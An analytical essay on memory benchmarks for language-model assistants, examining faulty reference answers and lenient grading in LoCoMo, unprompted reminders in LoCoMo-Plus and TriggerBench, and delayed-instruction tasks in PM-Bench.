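Penfield is developing its own memory software, so it has a reason to discredit a benchmark that its rivals use in their advertising. However, it published its scripts and the full list of errors, and other groups have found similar problems. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, used 314 questions from two of the ten conversations to test a memory system built at East China Normal University. They found 19 faulty reference answers, about the 20 expected from Penfield's error rate. The faults included wrong people, wrong dates and unsupported claims about time. Petrov and colleagues, who also sell a memory system, say they had noticed many of the errors before they read the 6.4% estimate. They add that users have reported a few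 similar errors in LongMemEval.

Jonelagadda, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemosyne*, criticized LoCoMo's reference answers before the audit. For a question about what John's degree might be in, the reference answer is political science, public administration or public affairs. They point out that John shows a certificate for a degree in graphic design in the same session as the cited evidence. They defend their own system's answer, "Mechanical Engineering", because John had worked for a mechanical engineering company, but the certificate they describe contradicts that answer too.

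Jonelagadda and colleagues' other example is a question about which personality traits Melanie might say Caroline has. The reference answer is "Thoughtful, authentic, driven", and the grader rejected "Inspiring, strong, passionate", although other sessions support that answer. The reference answer is incomplete rather than false. They found these cases by rereading answers that the grader had marked wrong, a method that misses any errors that raised their system's score.

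The evidence labels are incomplete as well. *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines 429 questions for which its system retrieved none of the labelled sessions. The grader still marked 52 of the system's answers correct. For example, the labels list only the first session as evidence for a question about Caroline's identity, although sessions 11 to 15 also mention that she is a transgender woman. Some of the 52 may also be wrong answers that the grader accepted.

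Faulty reference answers can also distort findings about why systems fail. To test reading, *EvalMem* gives a model the correct evidence and grades its answer against the reference. If the reference is wrong, a right answer can count as a reading fault. *EvalMem* found reading faults on 6.5% of its 1,986 LoCoMo questions, and the 99 faulty answers make up 5.0% of those questions. Faulty references could therefore account for a large part of the apparent reading faults.

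### The instruction to grade generously

Automatic graders also introduce errors. Later LoCoMo tests reused MemGPT's instruction to grade generously by accepting any response on the same topic as the reference answer. Mem0's grading prompt repeats the instruction almost word for word, and Jonelagadda and colleagues used the MemGPT prompt with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

The instruction addresses a real problem, because reference answers are short, models often write full sentences, and a strict grader may reject a correct answer for its wording. Yu and colleagues found graders that treated "45 minutes" and "45 minutes each way" as different answers, and that did not match "last week" to the right date. One grader ignored a correct answer because the response also said that the conversation gave no exact date.

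But the topic is usually in the question already. If the runner asks "When is my race?", the reply "You have a race coming up later this year" is on topic but adds almost nothing to the question. A system could give that reply without finding either date.

Penfield Labs tested how often an automatic grader accepts vague wrong answers. For each of the 1,540 questions, it generated an answer that identified the subject but missed every specific detail. For example, if the question is "What did Caroline research?" and the reference answer is "Adoption agencies", the vague answer might be "She was looking into her options for the future". GPT-4o-mini, using the prompts from published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of these answers, or about 967. When an answer instead contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, the grader caught it about 89% of the time.

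A weak search tends to produce vague answers, since it may find the right conversation but not the detail. The instruction to grade generously therefore favours systems that should score lower on a memory benchmark.

Penfield Labs goes too far when it concludes that score differences smaller than 63% cannot be interpreted. The 63% is the share of vague wrong answers that passed, so its effect on a system's score depends on how often the system gives such answers.

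### Why graders can agree with people and still fail this test

Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, 2% vaguely and 8% with a specific error. A grader with Penfield's error rates would accept 63% of the vague answers and 11% of the specific errors. If it also accepted every correct answer, it would agree with a careful person on about 97.9% of the questions, even though it accepted most of the vague answers.

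The same grader would be much less accurate on a system that answered 60% of questions correctly and the other 40% vaguely. It would score this system at about 85% and the first system at about 92%, so a true gap of 30 points would appear as 7. An agreement figure therefore depends on the mix of answers as well as on the grader.

Hu and colleagues, the developers of EverMemOS, checked GPT-4o-mini on 25 answers from LoCoMo and 25 from LongMemEval, with five people judging each answer. The grader agreed with 98.4% of the human judgements on LoCoMo and 99.2% on LongMemEval. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.891 and 0.978. It is defined as

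$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. For LoCoMo, the two published figures imply that *p*<sub>e</sub> was about 0.853. Two markers who each rejected 8% of the answers at random would agree that often, because 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853. So only about 2 of the 25 LoCoMo answers were wrong. The same calculation gives about 6 for LongMemEval. The check shows that GPT-4o-mini recognises right answers, but 2 wrong answers say very little about which wrong answers it would accept.

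### A larger check, with the opposite result

In a much more demanding check, Yu and colleagues had three experts review every decision their grader made on 13 methods, covering 1,300 answers on LongMemEval and 3,768 on LoCoMo. The grader was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the grading prompts released for each benchmark. Its decisions matched the experts' majority decision on 97.38% of the LongMemEval answers and 92.20% of the LoCoMo answers.

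On LongMemEval, the grader made both kinds of error about equally often, rejecting 18 right answers and accepting 16 wrong ones. On LoCoMo, it made 294 errors, and in 293 of them it rejected a right answer. About a third of the LoCoMo answers, nearly 1,300, were wrong, and the grader accepted only one of them.

Penfield's result therefore doesn't apply to every grader. The two tests used different models and answers, and probably different prompts. Yu and colleagues' answering prompt told the model to say what was missing instead of inventing facts. Replies that admit to missing information are easier to reject than Penfield's planted answers, which hid what was missing. The experts also saw the grader's decision when they reviewed each answer, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

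Their corrections raised every LoCoMo score, but not by the same amount. The table shows six of the twelve methods.

| Method | Grader's score | Score after human correction |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 41% | 49% |
| Mem0 | 45% | 56% |
| Plain search, 50 messages | 66% | 74% |
| NanoMemory | 68% | 72% |
| LazyMem, 4-billion-parameter version | 68% | 75% |
| LazyMem, 32-billion-parameter version | 69% | 75% |

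NanoMemory, which filters its search results before passing them to the reader, scored two points above plain search before the correction and two points below it afterward. The corrections changed scores by 4.1 to 11.2 points, so they could reverse a gap of up to about 7 points. The wide gap between MemoryBank and LazyMem barely changed.

Agreement was similarly high in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory over long tasks, where the automatic grader agreed with people on 92.67% of 300 answers. This figure alone doesn't show whether the grader was too lenient or too strict.

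Some researchers also compare one grader with another. This is weaker evidence, because two models can share a fault. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of conversations that include pictures. The researchers had a second model regrade the answers, and its kappa with their main grader was 0.93. They also checked the grader against the consensus of three people. *MemUse* (2026) tests whether a chatbot works old facts into its replies naturally, which takes more judgement to grade than a date does. On 56 of these replies, a second GPT model had a kappa of 0.89 with the usual grader. Kappa between the usual grader and two human markers ranged from 0.21 to 0.65. The two people had a kappa of 0.57 with each other, so part of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task.

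### Scores above the ceiling

If all 99 of the reference answers that Penfield lists are wrong, and a grader applies them strictly, a system that always answers truthfully can earn at most 1,441 points out of 1,540, or 93.57%. The score of 93.70% that *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reports for RAW-RAG, its plain search system, equals 1,443 points. RAW-RAG must therefore have received credit for at least two faulty items. (The figure seems to be an average of several runs, since some of its category scores don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, but the average is still two points above the ceiling.)

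A system can earn such credit by making the same mistake as the reference answer, such as picking the same wrong day for "last Saturday". It can also earn credit for a true answer if the grader overlooks how that answer differs from a false reference, for instance by accepting "a red sports car" as a match for the Ferrari in the reference.

An excess of two points is weak evidence, because it would disappear if Penfield had misjudged two of its 99 cases. Higher scores are harder to explain this way. RAW-RAG's 94.55% with newer search models equals 1,456 points, which requires credit for at least 15 faulty items. ByteRover's published 96.1% would equal 1,480 points if it covers the same questions, and that would require credit for at least 39 faulty items. In this range, a system can gain points by agreeing with the benchmark's errors, so a higher score may not mean better memory.

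### Which differences survive

EverMemOS and RAW-RAG both used GPT-4.1-mini as the reader model. EverMemOS scored 93.05%, or 1,433 points on 1,540 questions, ten points fewer than RAW-RAG. We can't tell from these scores which system is better. The gap of 0.65 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.9 percentage points if the questions are treated as independent. There are also almost ten times as many faulty reference answers as points separating the systems.

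Category scores are even less certain because they depend on fewer questions. RAW-RAG's 80.21% on the open-domain category, which asks for inferences from the conversation, equals 77 correct answers out of 96. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

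With $\hat{p} = 77/96$, $n = 96$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. EverMemOS and SimpleMem each answered 73 of these questions correctly (76%), and MemMachine answered 69 (72%). All three scores are inside the interval, so the category does not establish an order among the four systems. MemOS, with 62 correct answers, is probably worse than RAW-RAG, but the 15-point gap is only about 2.4 standard errors. Mem0, with 48 correct answers, is clearly behind.

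The true uncertainty is probably larger than these margins, because LoCoMo's questions come from only ten conversations. However, all the systems answer the same questions, so comparing two systems only on the questions where their results differ could detect smaller gaps. That comparison would require results for each question, which a table of averages does not provide.

Errors in the answer key matter much less when the gap between systems is large. The full-context baseline scored 80.60% with the same reader model, about 202 points below RAW-RAG. Even if RAW-RAG had received credit for all 99 faulty items and the baseline for none, RAW-RAG would still lead by 103 points on the other 1,441 questions. By the same reasoning, faulty reference answers alone cannot explain any LoCoMo lead of more than 99 points, or 6.4 percentage points.

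A lenient grader could still inflate a gap of that size if one system tends to answer vaguely when it lacks a fact and the other answers "I don't know". To rule this out, researchers could grade both systems again without the generous instruction and have people read a sample of the answers that passed.

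## When nobody asks: tests of unstated constraints and unprompted reminders

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover situations like the runner's request for flights to Lisbon, where an earlier statement matters but nobody asks about it. LoCoMo-Plus tests whether a reply takes an old remark into account, and TriggerBench tests whether a model warns a user who is about to overlook one.

### Old remarks and later messages

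*Locomo-Plus* gives the example of a user who says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks, "Should I start watching that new TV series everyone is talking about?" Without the earlier remark, yes and no are equally reasonable answers. An assistant that remembers the remark should recognize that the series could distract the user from studying.

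The benchmark has 401 items like this. A language model wrote two-line exchanges containing something worth remembering, and people removed those that wouldn't help an assistant later. A model then wrote messages that the same speaker might send a week to several months later. It was told not to reuse nouns or verbs from the first exchange. The researchers discarded pairs whose two parts were too similar in wording or meaning. People then checked that a helpful reply depended on the earlier statement, and the researchers inserted both parts into a LoCoMo conversation. The earlier statements are of four types.

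| Type | Earlier statement | Later message |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The speaker gave up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis | They hardly recognise the person who used to eat without thinking of the consequences |
| State | They feel hollow after their boss yelled at them over a mistake | They have redesigned the workflow so that the mistake can't happen again |
| Goal | They are saving up for a vintage convertible | They have realised that camping trips make them happier than buying things |
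| Value | They turn down rushed jobs to protect their team's wellbeing | They have noticed how exhausted their own family looks |

None of these later messages is a question, so there is no single right answer. The paper defines a correct reply as any reply consistent with the earlier statement. If *c* is the constraint that the statement creates, the set of correct replies is

$$\mathcal{A}_c = \{a \mid a \text{ is consistent with } c\}$$

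Under the automatic grader's instructions, which are stricter than this definition, a reply is correct only if it explicitly acknowledges the earlier statement or adapts to it. "I'd skip it, the reviews are terrible" is consistent with studying for an exam, but it should fail because it shows no memory of the exam. A friendly reply about camping should also fail unless it takes the convertible into account. This rule suits a memory test, since a generic reply is no evidence of memory. But it also penalises a model for deliberately leaving out a remark it has retained. For example, someone who has just fixed a mistake at work may not want to hear about their boss again.

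### Rechecking the LoCoMo-Plus gap

Every model and memory system in the paper scored much lower on the new items than on LoCoMo's original questions.

| Model or system | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.78 | 26.06 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 62.99 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.64 | 17.20 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.24 | 15.80 |
| GPT-4o with plain search (best of three) | 45.32 | 15.55 |

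The two columns cover different items, marked under different rules. Graders could mark many of the LoCoMo answers partly correct, but they mark each LoCoMo-Plus reply either right or wrong. The paper reports that changing the grading model moved scores by at most 3.3 points, but those scores are for the original LoCoMo questions, so the check gives little evidence of how reliably the grader marks LoCoMo-Plus replies.

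The LoCoMo-Plus scores may also be too low. *Madeleine* (2026), which introduces another memory system, reran the benchmark's released code. GPT-4o, given the whole conversation, scored 44.8% on a sample of 58 items, more than double the published 21.05%. The standard error for that sample is about 6.5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini scored 44.9% on all 401 items. If the rerun is right, GPT-4o's gap between the two benchmarks shrinks from 42 points to about 18.

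*JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had also reported a low baseline of 21.70% for GPT-4.1-mini with the whole conversation. *Madeleine* obtained 37.7% with the same model as both reader and grader. The cause of these differences is unclear, but they make the published full-conversation scores a poor basis for claims about how badly models do.

Better search raises the scores a great deal. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores each passage with notes, written by a language model, about situations in which the passage might matter. For a colleague's seafood allergy, a note might mention choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. The system compares later messages with both the passage and its notes. It scored 74.81% on LoCoMo-Plus, with GPT-4o writing the replies and the benchmark's own procedure grading them.

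This result helps to separate failures of memory from failures caused by the marking rule. GPT-4o passed about 75% of the items when T-Mem selected the passages, so the rule cannot make more than about 25% of them impossible to pass. With the whole conversation, it failed 55% of the items in the *Madeleine* sample. At least 30 points of that failure rate must have another cause, most likely failing to find the old remark or see its relevance. Part of the improvement may come from the shorter prompt, because giving a model a few selected passages suggests that they matter.

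Three of T-Mem's researchers also worked on LoCoMo-Plus, which may have helped them design a system for it. But Chen and colleagues, a separate group, reached 62.59% with GPT-4.1-mini and a different design. When Guo and colleagues removed the two kinds of notes that T-Mem attaches to whole scenes, its score fell by 22.19 points on LoCoMo-Plus but only 0.40 on LoCoMo. Testing only on LoCoMo would have made the notes seem almost useless.

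LoCoMo-Plus has no direct questions about the earlier statements its tests rely on. If a model ignores an exam mentioned earlier, its score therefore doesn't show whether it would have remembered the exam when asked.

### How a TriggerBench item works

TriggerBench adds those direct questions. Its 488 scenarios are of five kinds, and all follow the same sequence. The user mentions something in passing, without asking for a reminder. After several turns on other matters, the user sends a message, the trigger, that is harmless by itself but risky in light of the earlier statement. The model should respond with a warning or reminder, which Zhang and colleagues call the intervention.

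| Kind | Earlier statement | Trigger | Expected reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed state | The user will share their screen with a client | Their presentation is over and they are opening their bank's website | Stop sharing the screen |
| Time | Lab samples must go into the centrifuge in 45 minutes | After 38 minutes, the user is leaving for lunch | Move the samples first |
| Rule | The user will not place any takeout order over $50 for two weeks | Two days later, they want to order an $85 sushi platter | The order breaks the limit |
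| Suspended task | The user stops writing a performance review to help a cousin with maths | The cousin understands and is going to sleep | Return to the review |
| Coding | The user turned off an administrator check while debugging | They want to release the software | Restore the check |

The researchers wrote 82 scenarios by hand and used a language model to produce more. They then kept only the scenarios where GPT-4.1 gave the right reminder when it received just the earlier statement and the trigger, but failed when it received only the trigger. The second condition excludes warnings that a model could give from common sense. For example, a model might tell anyone releasing software to check their security settings, even if it remembered nothing about the user.

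Most scenarios also have variants. In one, the user adds a competing request to the trigger, such as asking how long a rent payment takes to go through. In another, the risk is gone before the trigger arrives, for instance because the client pointed out that the screen was still visible and the user stopped sharing it. The assistant should then say nothing about the screen. Including variants, the benchmark has 1,265 tasks. GPT-4o grades the replies and accepts any wording that conveys the reminder. On 104 responses, it agreed with each of two researchers about 94% of the time.

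### The same dialogue with and without a question

Zhang and colleagues also wrote 440 direct questions, one for each scenario outside coding, and added them to the same dialogues. For example, if the user had left a laptop charger in a conference room, the question would be where they had put it. The researchers then lengthened the dialogues with unrelated material.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of direct questions correctly in dialogues of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave unprompted reminders over 90% of the time when it saw only the earlier statement and the trigger, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. The reminder rate of a Qwen3 model that reasons before replying fell from 96% to 44%.

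This is the strongest evidence that a model can recall a fact when asked but fail to use it unprompted, because the model, the dialogue and the general instructions stay the same and only the question changes. The model could report the fact when asked, and it usually made the inference when nothing separated the two messages, so neither forgetting nor the difficulty of the inference explains the failure. The gap between LoCoMo and LoCoMo-Plus scores is weaker evidence because the questions and the marking rule both change.

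The comparison favors direct recall because the researchers kept a direct question only if a model had answered it correctly in the original short dialogue. This selection partly explains the near-perfect scores on short dialogues, but not why recall stayed so high at 100,000 tokens.

A missing reminder can also mean that the model noticed the problem and didn't mention it. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" and not to worry about being annoying. The share of needed reminders it gave rose from 60% to 88%, so it must have been able to make many of the connections it hadn't mentioned before. Reluctance is less likely to explain the decline in longer dialogues, because the instructions were the same for short and long ones.

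Asking for a reminder in advance also helped. The researchers added a sentence to the earlier statement asking for a reminder if the user seemed to have forgotten, without specifying when. On changed-state scenarios, GPT-4.1 improved from 57.4% to 100% in short dialogues and from 31.5% to 80.6% at 40,000 tokens. The request may make the statement easier to pick out later, or it may tell the model that the user wants to be interrupted.

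In another experiment, the Qwen3 reasoning model had to solve a competition mathematics problem between the statement and the trigger. It gave the reminder unprompted about 76% of the time after short solutions and about 40% of the time after the longest ones. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47.1% when the model had solved the problem and 37.8% when it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues call this difference statistically robust and suggest that reminders could measure a model's spare reasoning capacity. But the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors even if every trial is treated as independent, and the trials used just 30 problems. The decline with length is much better supported than the claim about spare capacity.

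### The always-remind strategy

A model can catch every risk by reminding the user at every opportunity. The scenarios with resolved risks make this strategy visible, because a reminder is unnecessary there. The table gives the share of correct responses in short dialogues. Its last row is calculated for a hypothetical system that always gives the relevant reminder.

| Model | Risk present | Risk present, with competing request | Risk resolved | Overall |
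|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.91% | 22.34% | 82.70% | 51.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.36% | 36.68% | 76.82% | 60.00% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.83% | 64.14% | 62.63% | 74.86% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.75% | 64.55% | 42.90% | 69.33% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.16% | 91.60% | 43.94% | 83.24% |
| Reminds every time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 77.2% |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave the needed reminder in 479 of 488 scenarios, but it also gave an unneeded one in 162 of the 289 scenarios where the risk was gone. These unneeded reminders are hard to see in the overall score because active risks make up 77% of the tasks. A system that reminded the user every time would score higher than every model in the table except GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

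The rate of needed reminders minus the rate of unneeded ones roughly measures how well a model distinguishes when a reminder is needed from when it isn't. The difference is 46 percentage points for GPT-4o, 50 for GPT-4.1, 55 for the Qwen3 model and 42 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. So GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on active risks doesn't show that it is better than GPT-4o at making this distinction. The measure is rough because only the changed-state, rule and coding scenarios have resolved versions, and it leaves out the competing requests, where GPT-5.2 had by far the largest lead.

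Some of the false alarms may be grading errors. In the changed-state and coding scenarios, the grader doesn't see the user's message resolving the risk. If the model says, "Good that you've stopped sharing your screen", the grader could mistake this for a warning. In some cases, a redundant reminder also barely inconveniences the user. Reading an unnecessary reminder about a cello in the boot takes a passenger a second, which matters much less than leaving the cello behind.

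Changing the instructions mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. The prompt that made GPT-4o more vigilant lowered its score on resolved risks from 88.3% to 53.3%. Telling GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty raised its score on resolved risks from 41.7% to 55.0%, but lowered its score with a competing request from 92% to 57%.

LoCoMo-Plus can't detect this strategy because it has no items in which an old remark has stopped being relevant. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for concern in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*. They ran T-Mem on PM-Bench, Liu and Gabriel's test in which agents carry out delayed instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, T-Mem led the agent to find old intentions more often, which raised the share of tasks done on time from 43% to 63% but also raised false alarms, where the agent acts on an intention when nothing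 is due, from 22.5 to 36.25 per 100 steps.

Bei and colleagues also used ProactiveBench, in which an agent watches a person write or code and decides after each event whether to offer help. Adding plain search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 from 0.17 to 0.61 but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.51 to 0.36, so better access to the past does not reliably improve the timing of an assistant's offers. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the TriggerBench results, and the November study used models of a similar age or older. Models released later in 2026 may be better at deciding when to speak.

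### Why similarity search misses the earlier statement

GPT-4.1 scored 60.00% on TriggerBench with the whole short dialogue in its prompt and 51.62% with six messages returned by a plain search that used the trigger as its query. In the scenarios about changed states, time and suspended tasks, at least 94% of triggers shared no content words with the earlier statement. In the time scenarios, the trigger was slightly less similar in meaning to the statement than to the unrelated messages (average similarity 0.464 versus 0.473).

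The next table shows how often the search returned the earlier statement. For rule scenarios with two statements, the figures are for the first.

| Kind of scenario | Trigger only | With competing request |
|---|---|---|
| Changed state | 72.2% | 24.1% |
| Time | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Rule | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Suspended task | 100% | 91.1% |
| Coding | 100% | 100% |

The dialogues about changed states and time average 16.6 messages. Six of the earlier messages chosen at random would include the statement about 38% of the time, so the search did worse than chance when there was a competing request. The extra request made the search favour messages on another subject. If the runner asked for flights to Lisbon and also wanted restaurant tips, the search would probably return old conversations about food.

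Rule scenarios were easier because their triggers repeat words from the rule, which makes them work much like direct questions. For example, the user who set a $50 limit on takeout later asks to place an order. The repeated words also helped when GPT-4o had the whole dialogue. At 100,000 tokens, it still gave about 90% of the needed reminders in rule scenarios, although its average over all scenarios had fallen below 40%.

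One memory system, a simplified version of Letta, beat the full-context baseline overall, scoring 62.29%. It keeps notes of up to 2,000 characters of important facts in the prompt at all times. In one scenario, a user who celebrates an anniversary at exactly 4:45 PM is sorting camera files and asks for the time. Plain search returned messages about photography, but Letta's notes included the anniversary. Those notes contained the relevant statement in 93% of the time scenarios.

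The simplified Letta gave more of the needed reminders than GPT-4.1 reading the whole dialogue (64.55% against 55.02%), but it also raised more false alarms, handling fewer resolved risks correctly (54.67% against 76.82%). A permanent note can keep a risk in view after the user has dealt with it. Plain search also did worse than GPT-4.1 on resolved risks, at 62.63%, perhaps because it sometimes returned the original statement of a risk without the later message that resolved the risk.

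### Returning to a suspended task

The 56 scenarios about suspended tasks come closest to testing whether a model keeps track of a goal. In the performance review example, the user says they will help their cousin and then return to what they were doing. The trigger is only that the cousin has understood the problem and is going to sleep. A model that mentions the review has connected the end of the interruption with the unfinished work.

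In short dialogues, GPT-4.1 did this 96.4% of the time. When the user added another request to the trigger, its score dropped to 23.2%, although the whole dialogue was still in the prompt. At 40,000 tokens, it scored 73.2% without the extra request and 0% with it. The model mostly answered the user's latest request and didn't mention the suspended task.

The behaviour is less spontaneous than it appears, because the model is instructed in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to watch for objects the user might leave behind, approaching commitments, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, which correspond to the four kinds of scenario outside coding. It is also told that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget, which may contribute to the false alarms. These instructions make the failures more striking, but they also mean that a model could succeed just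 by following the prompt.

Developers also train assistants to be helpful, and reminding a user about their review is an ordinary way to help. An assistant with no lasting aim could give the same reminder by working out from the dialogue what would be useful. In the scenario, writing the review is the user's task alone. To pass, the assistant only has to mention the review in its next reply, and it gets no chance to check later whether the user went back to the review.

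## Carrying out delayed instructions in a simulated week

In PM-Bench, a language-model agent goes through a simulated week and has to carry out instructions when they fall due. Liu and Gabriel published the benchmark in July 2026, adapting it from Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study how people remember errands. The agent has to keep track of many instructions over 80 steps and take the actions itself, whereas an item in TriggerBench, by Zhang and colleagues, ends with one reply to the user.

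### Virtual Week

Younger adults usually do better than older adults on prospective memory tasks in the laboratory, but often do worse in daily life. To investigate this, Rendell and Craik built a game that mimics daily life, described in *Virtual week and actual week* (2000). They expected older players to do better by using habits from their more structured lives, but younger players did better. When people did very similar tasks in their real lives, the older group generally did better. Performance in a simulated week can therefore be a poor guide to performance in a real one.

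*Cognitive and neural plasticity in older adults' prospective memory* (Rose, Rendell and colleagues, 2015) describes the rules. The player rolls a die and moves a token around a board, and each circuit is a day that starts at 7:00 am. Event cards describe situations such as breakfast and offer a choice of three activities. The player also has ten tasks a day, some tied to an event ("take medication at breakfast") and others to a time. To do a task, the player presses a "perform task" button and picks the task from a list that also contains four distractors. The cards don't prompt the player to press the button, so the list can help players remember what to do only after they have remembered that something is due.

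### One step of PM-Bench

PM-Bench is a text version of the game. Every agent gets the same week, with 81 scored tasks and 74 decoy actions. At each step, the agent reads a short description of what is happening, three options for the current activity, and a menu of possible actions. Before choosing, it can check any of 11 information channels, including a clock, email, a calendar, a bank balance and an appointment portal. It then picks one of the three options and any menu actions that seem due, up to eight.

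In one step, set during breakfast preparation, the agent can pour coffee, open a note or check the window. The menu also includes tasks such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form, grabbing a grocery bag, picking up a hold and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. To get the step right, the agent must pick one of the three activities and the antibiotic, and nothing else. The choice of activity affects the score only if the agent gives an invalid answer, so the activity is much less of a distraction than the word-rating tasks in Einstein and McDaniel's procedure.

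Some instructions change during the week. The agent might learn in the morning that it should pick up a replacement filter when the hardware counter clears, and later that it should wait for a follow-up text instead. Acting when the counter clears is then an error. Other tasks depend on information that the description never mentions. For example, the agent has to finish a form when the appointment portal posts it, but can only find out that the form has been posted by checking the portal. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that an agent that checked every necessary channel could complete every task on time, so any missed task was avoidable.

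PM-Bench's menu makes it easier than Virtual Week in one respect, because the menu appears at every step and the agent must make a decision about it, while a Virtual Week player has to decide to open the list. The antibiotic entry names its cue, so an agent that had forgotten the instruction could still guess correctly at breakfast. The instructions also state that the agent is taking a prospective memory evaluation and will have to check some channels without a reminder.

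### Set-F1

The set of actions due at step *t*, written *D*<sub>t</sub>, contains the tasks whose time or cue has arrived, after any cancellations and changes. If *C*<sub>t</sub> is the set the agent chose, then over the whole week

$$TP = \sum_t |C_t \cap D_t|, \quad FP = \sum_t |C_t \setminus D_t|, \quad FN = \sum_t |D_t \setminus C_t|$$

These are the counts of correct, false and missed actions. The main score combines them:

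$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

If 70 actions are due in a shorter week, and an agent takes 40 of them, misses 30 and takes 15 that were not due, its Set-F1 is 80/(80 + 15 + 30), or 0.64. In the benchmark's actual week, an agent that took all 81 due actions along with 300 that were not due would score 162/(162 + 300), or about 0.35. Reminding the user every time, which did well on TriggerBench's overall score, would score poorly here.

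The formula penalizes a late action more than a missed one. If the agent takes the antibiotic one step after breakfast, the formula counts both a missed action at breakfast and a false action at the next step. This suits a task such as joining a call, but a late action is often better than none.

### What the 65.1% refers to

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups, for 64 results. Sixteen of these are replays, which apply a different voting rule to information gathered in an earlier run. The table gives the average Set-F1 of the eight models in each setup and the total number of false actions. It also shows how many tasks the agents did on time when the cue was on the clock or in another hidden channel. Some figures in the last column are calculated from the published rates for each channel.

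| Setup | Set-F1 | False actions | Clock tasks | Other hidden channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no aid | 60.0% | 199 | 46.4% | 3.3% |
| To-do list, rewritten at every step | 62.8% | 134 | 45.3% | 1.7% |
| Periodic nudge, if the agent turns it on | 65.1% | 178 | 54.7% | 10.0% |
| Automatic nudge every hour | 56.6% | 422 | 55.2% | 10.8% |
| Automatic nudge every half hour | 57.8% | 489 | 60.4% | 15.8% |
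| Three subagents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 60.4% | 5.0% |
| Majority vote of the subagents (replay) | 37.2% | 655 | 67.7% | 16.7% |
| Unanimous vote of the subagents (replay) | 35.3% | 279 | 49.5% | 3.3% |

The abstract of the PM-Bench paper gives the best score as 65.1%, from an agent running on GPT-5.4. In the detailed results, however, 65.1% is the average for all eight models when they could turn on a periodic nudge, a message suggesting channels to check. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, the highest of the 64 results. Later papers use 65.1% as the score to beat.

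Even the ranking of the setups is fragile. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the Qwen models, went from 42.0% without aid to 71.9% with the optional nudge. That gain accounts for about three-quarters of the nudge setup's lead over the unaided agents. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list scores higher than the nudge, 65.0% to 64.1%. Each figure comes from a single run of one fixed week, so chance could have produced this jump. The models are also older than the leading ones of December 2026.

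The failures on hidden channels are much clearer. Unaided agents made 106 checks in total, or about 13 per simulated week, and did almost none of the tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock. Checking more often was not enough, since the setup with three subagents made 1,661 checks but completed only 5.0% of these tasks on time. Its performance on tasks with a cue in the visible description also fell to 45.2%. The agents had trouble both looking for information and deciding what to do with it.

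However, these failures have a limited effect on the main score. The published rates imply that 24 of the 81 tasks depend on the clock and only 15 on another hidden channel. An agent that checked no hidden channel except the clock, but did everything else perfectly, would score 0.90. The rates also imply that only seven tasks require the agent to carry a one-off intention over to a later day, and that nine test whether it follows a change. The best setup completed half of the cross-day tasks, and no setup exceeded 47.2% on the changed ones. A high Set-F1 can therefore hide poor performance on the tasks that most resemble long-term commitments.

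### Moving intentions into typed records

In September 2026, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, argued that much of this work is bookkeeping that ordinary code can do. ("SLM" stands for small language model.) Their system, the Prospective Intention Store, represents each intention as a record

$$I = (\varphi, \alpha, \sigma)$$

where φ is the trigger, α is the action and σ is the status: pending, done or cancelled. The filter errand would start with the hardware counter as φ, picking up the filter as α, and a status of pending. When the instruction changes, the follow-up text replaces the counter as φ.

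At each step, the language model extracts new intentions from the text and proposes changes to old ones. Code applies the changes and filters out records that cannot be due, such as those for another day or time. The model then decides which channels to check and which of the remaining actions to take, and code marks those actions as done. The model still has to understand the text, but it no longer has to keep the whole list of errands in its context or work out whether a scheduled time, such as 11:50, has arrived.

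Zhao and Wu compared this with using no store and with six existing memory designs, including plain search, Mem0 and Letta. None of the models received extra training.

| Model | No store | Best existing memory | Prospective Intention Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 54.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 52.5% | 57.2% |

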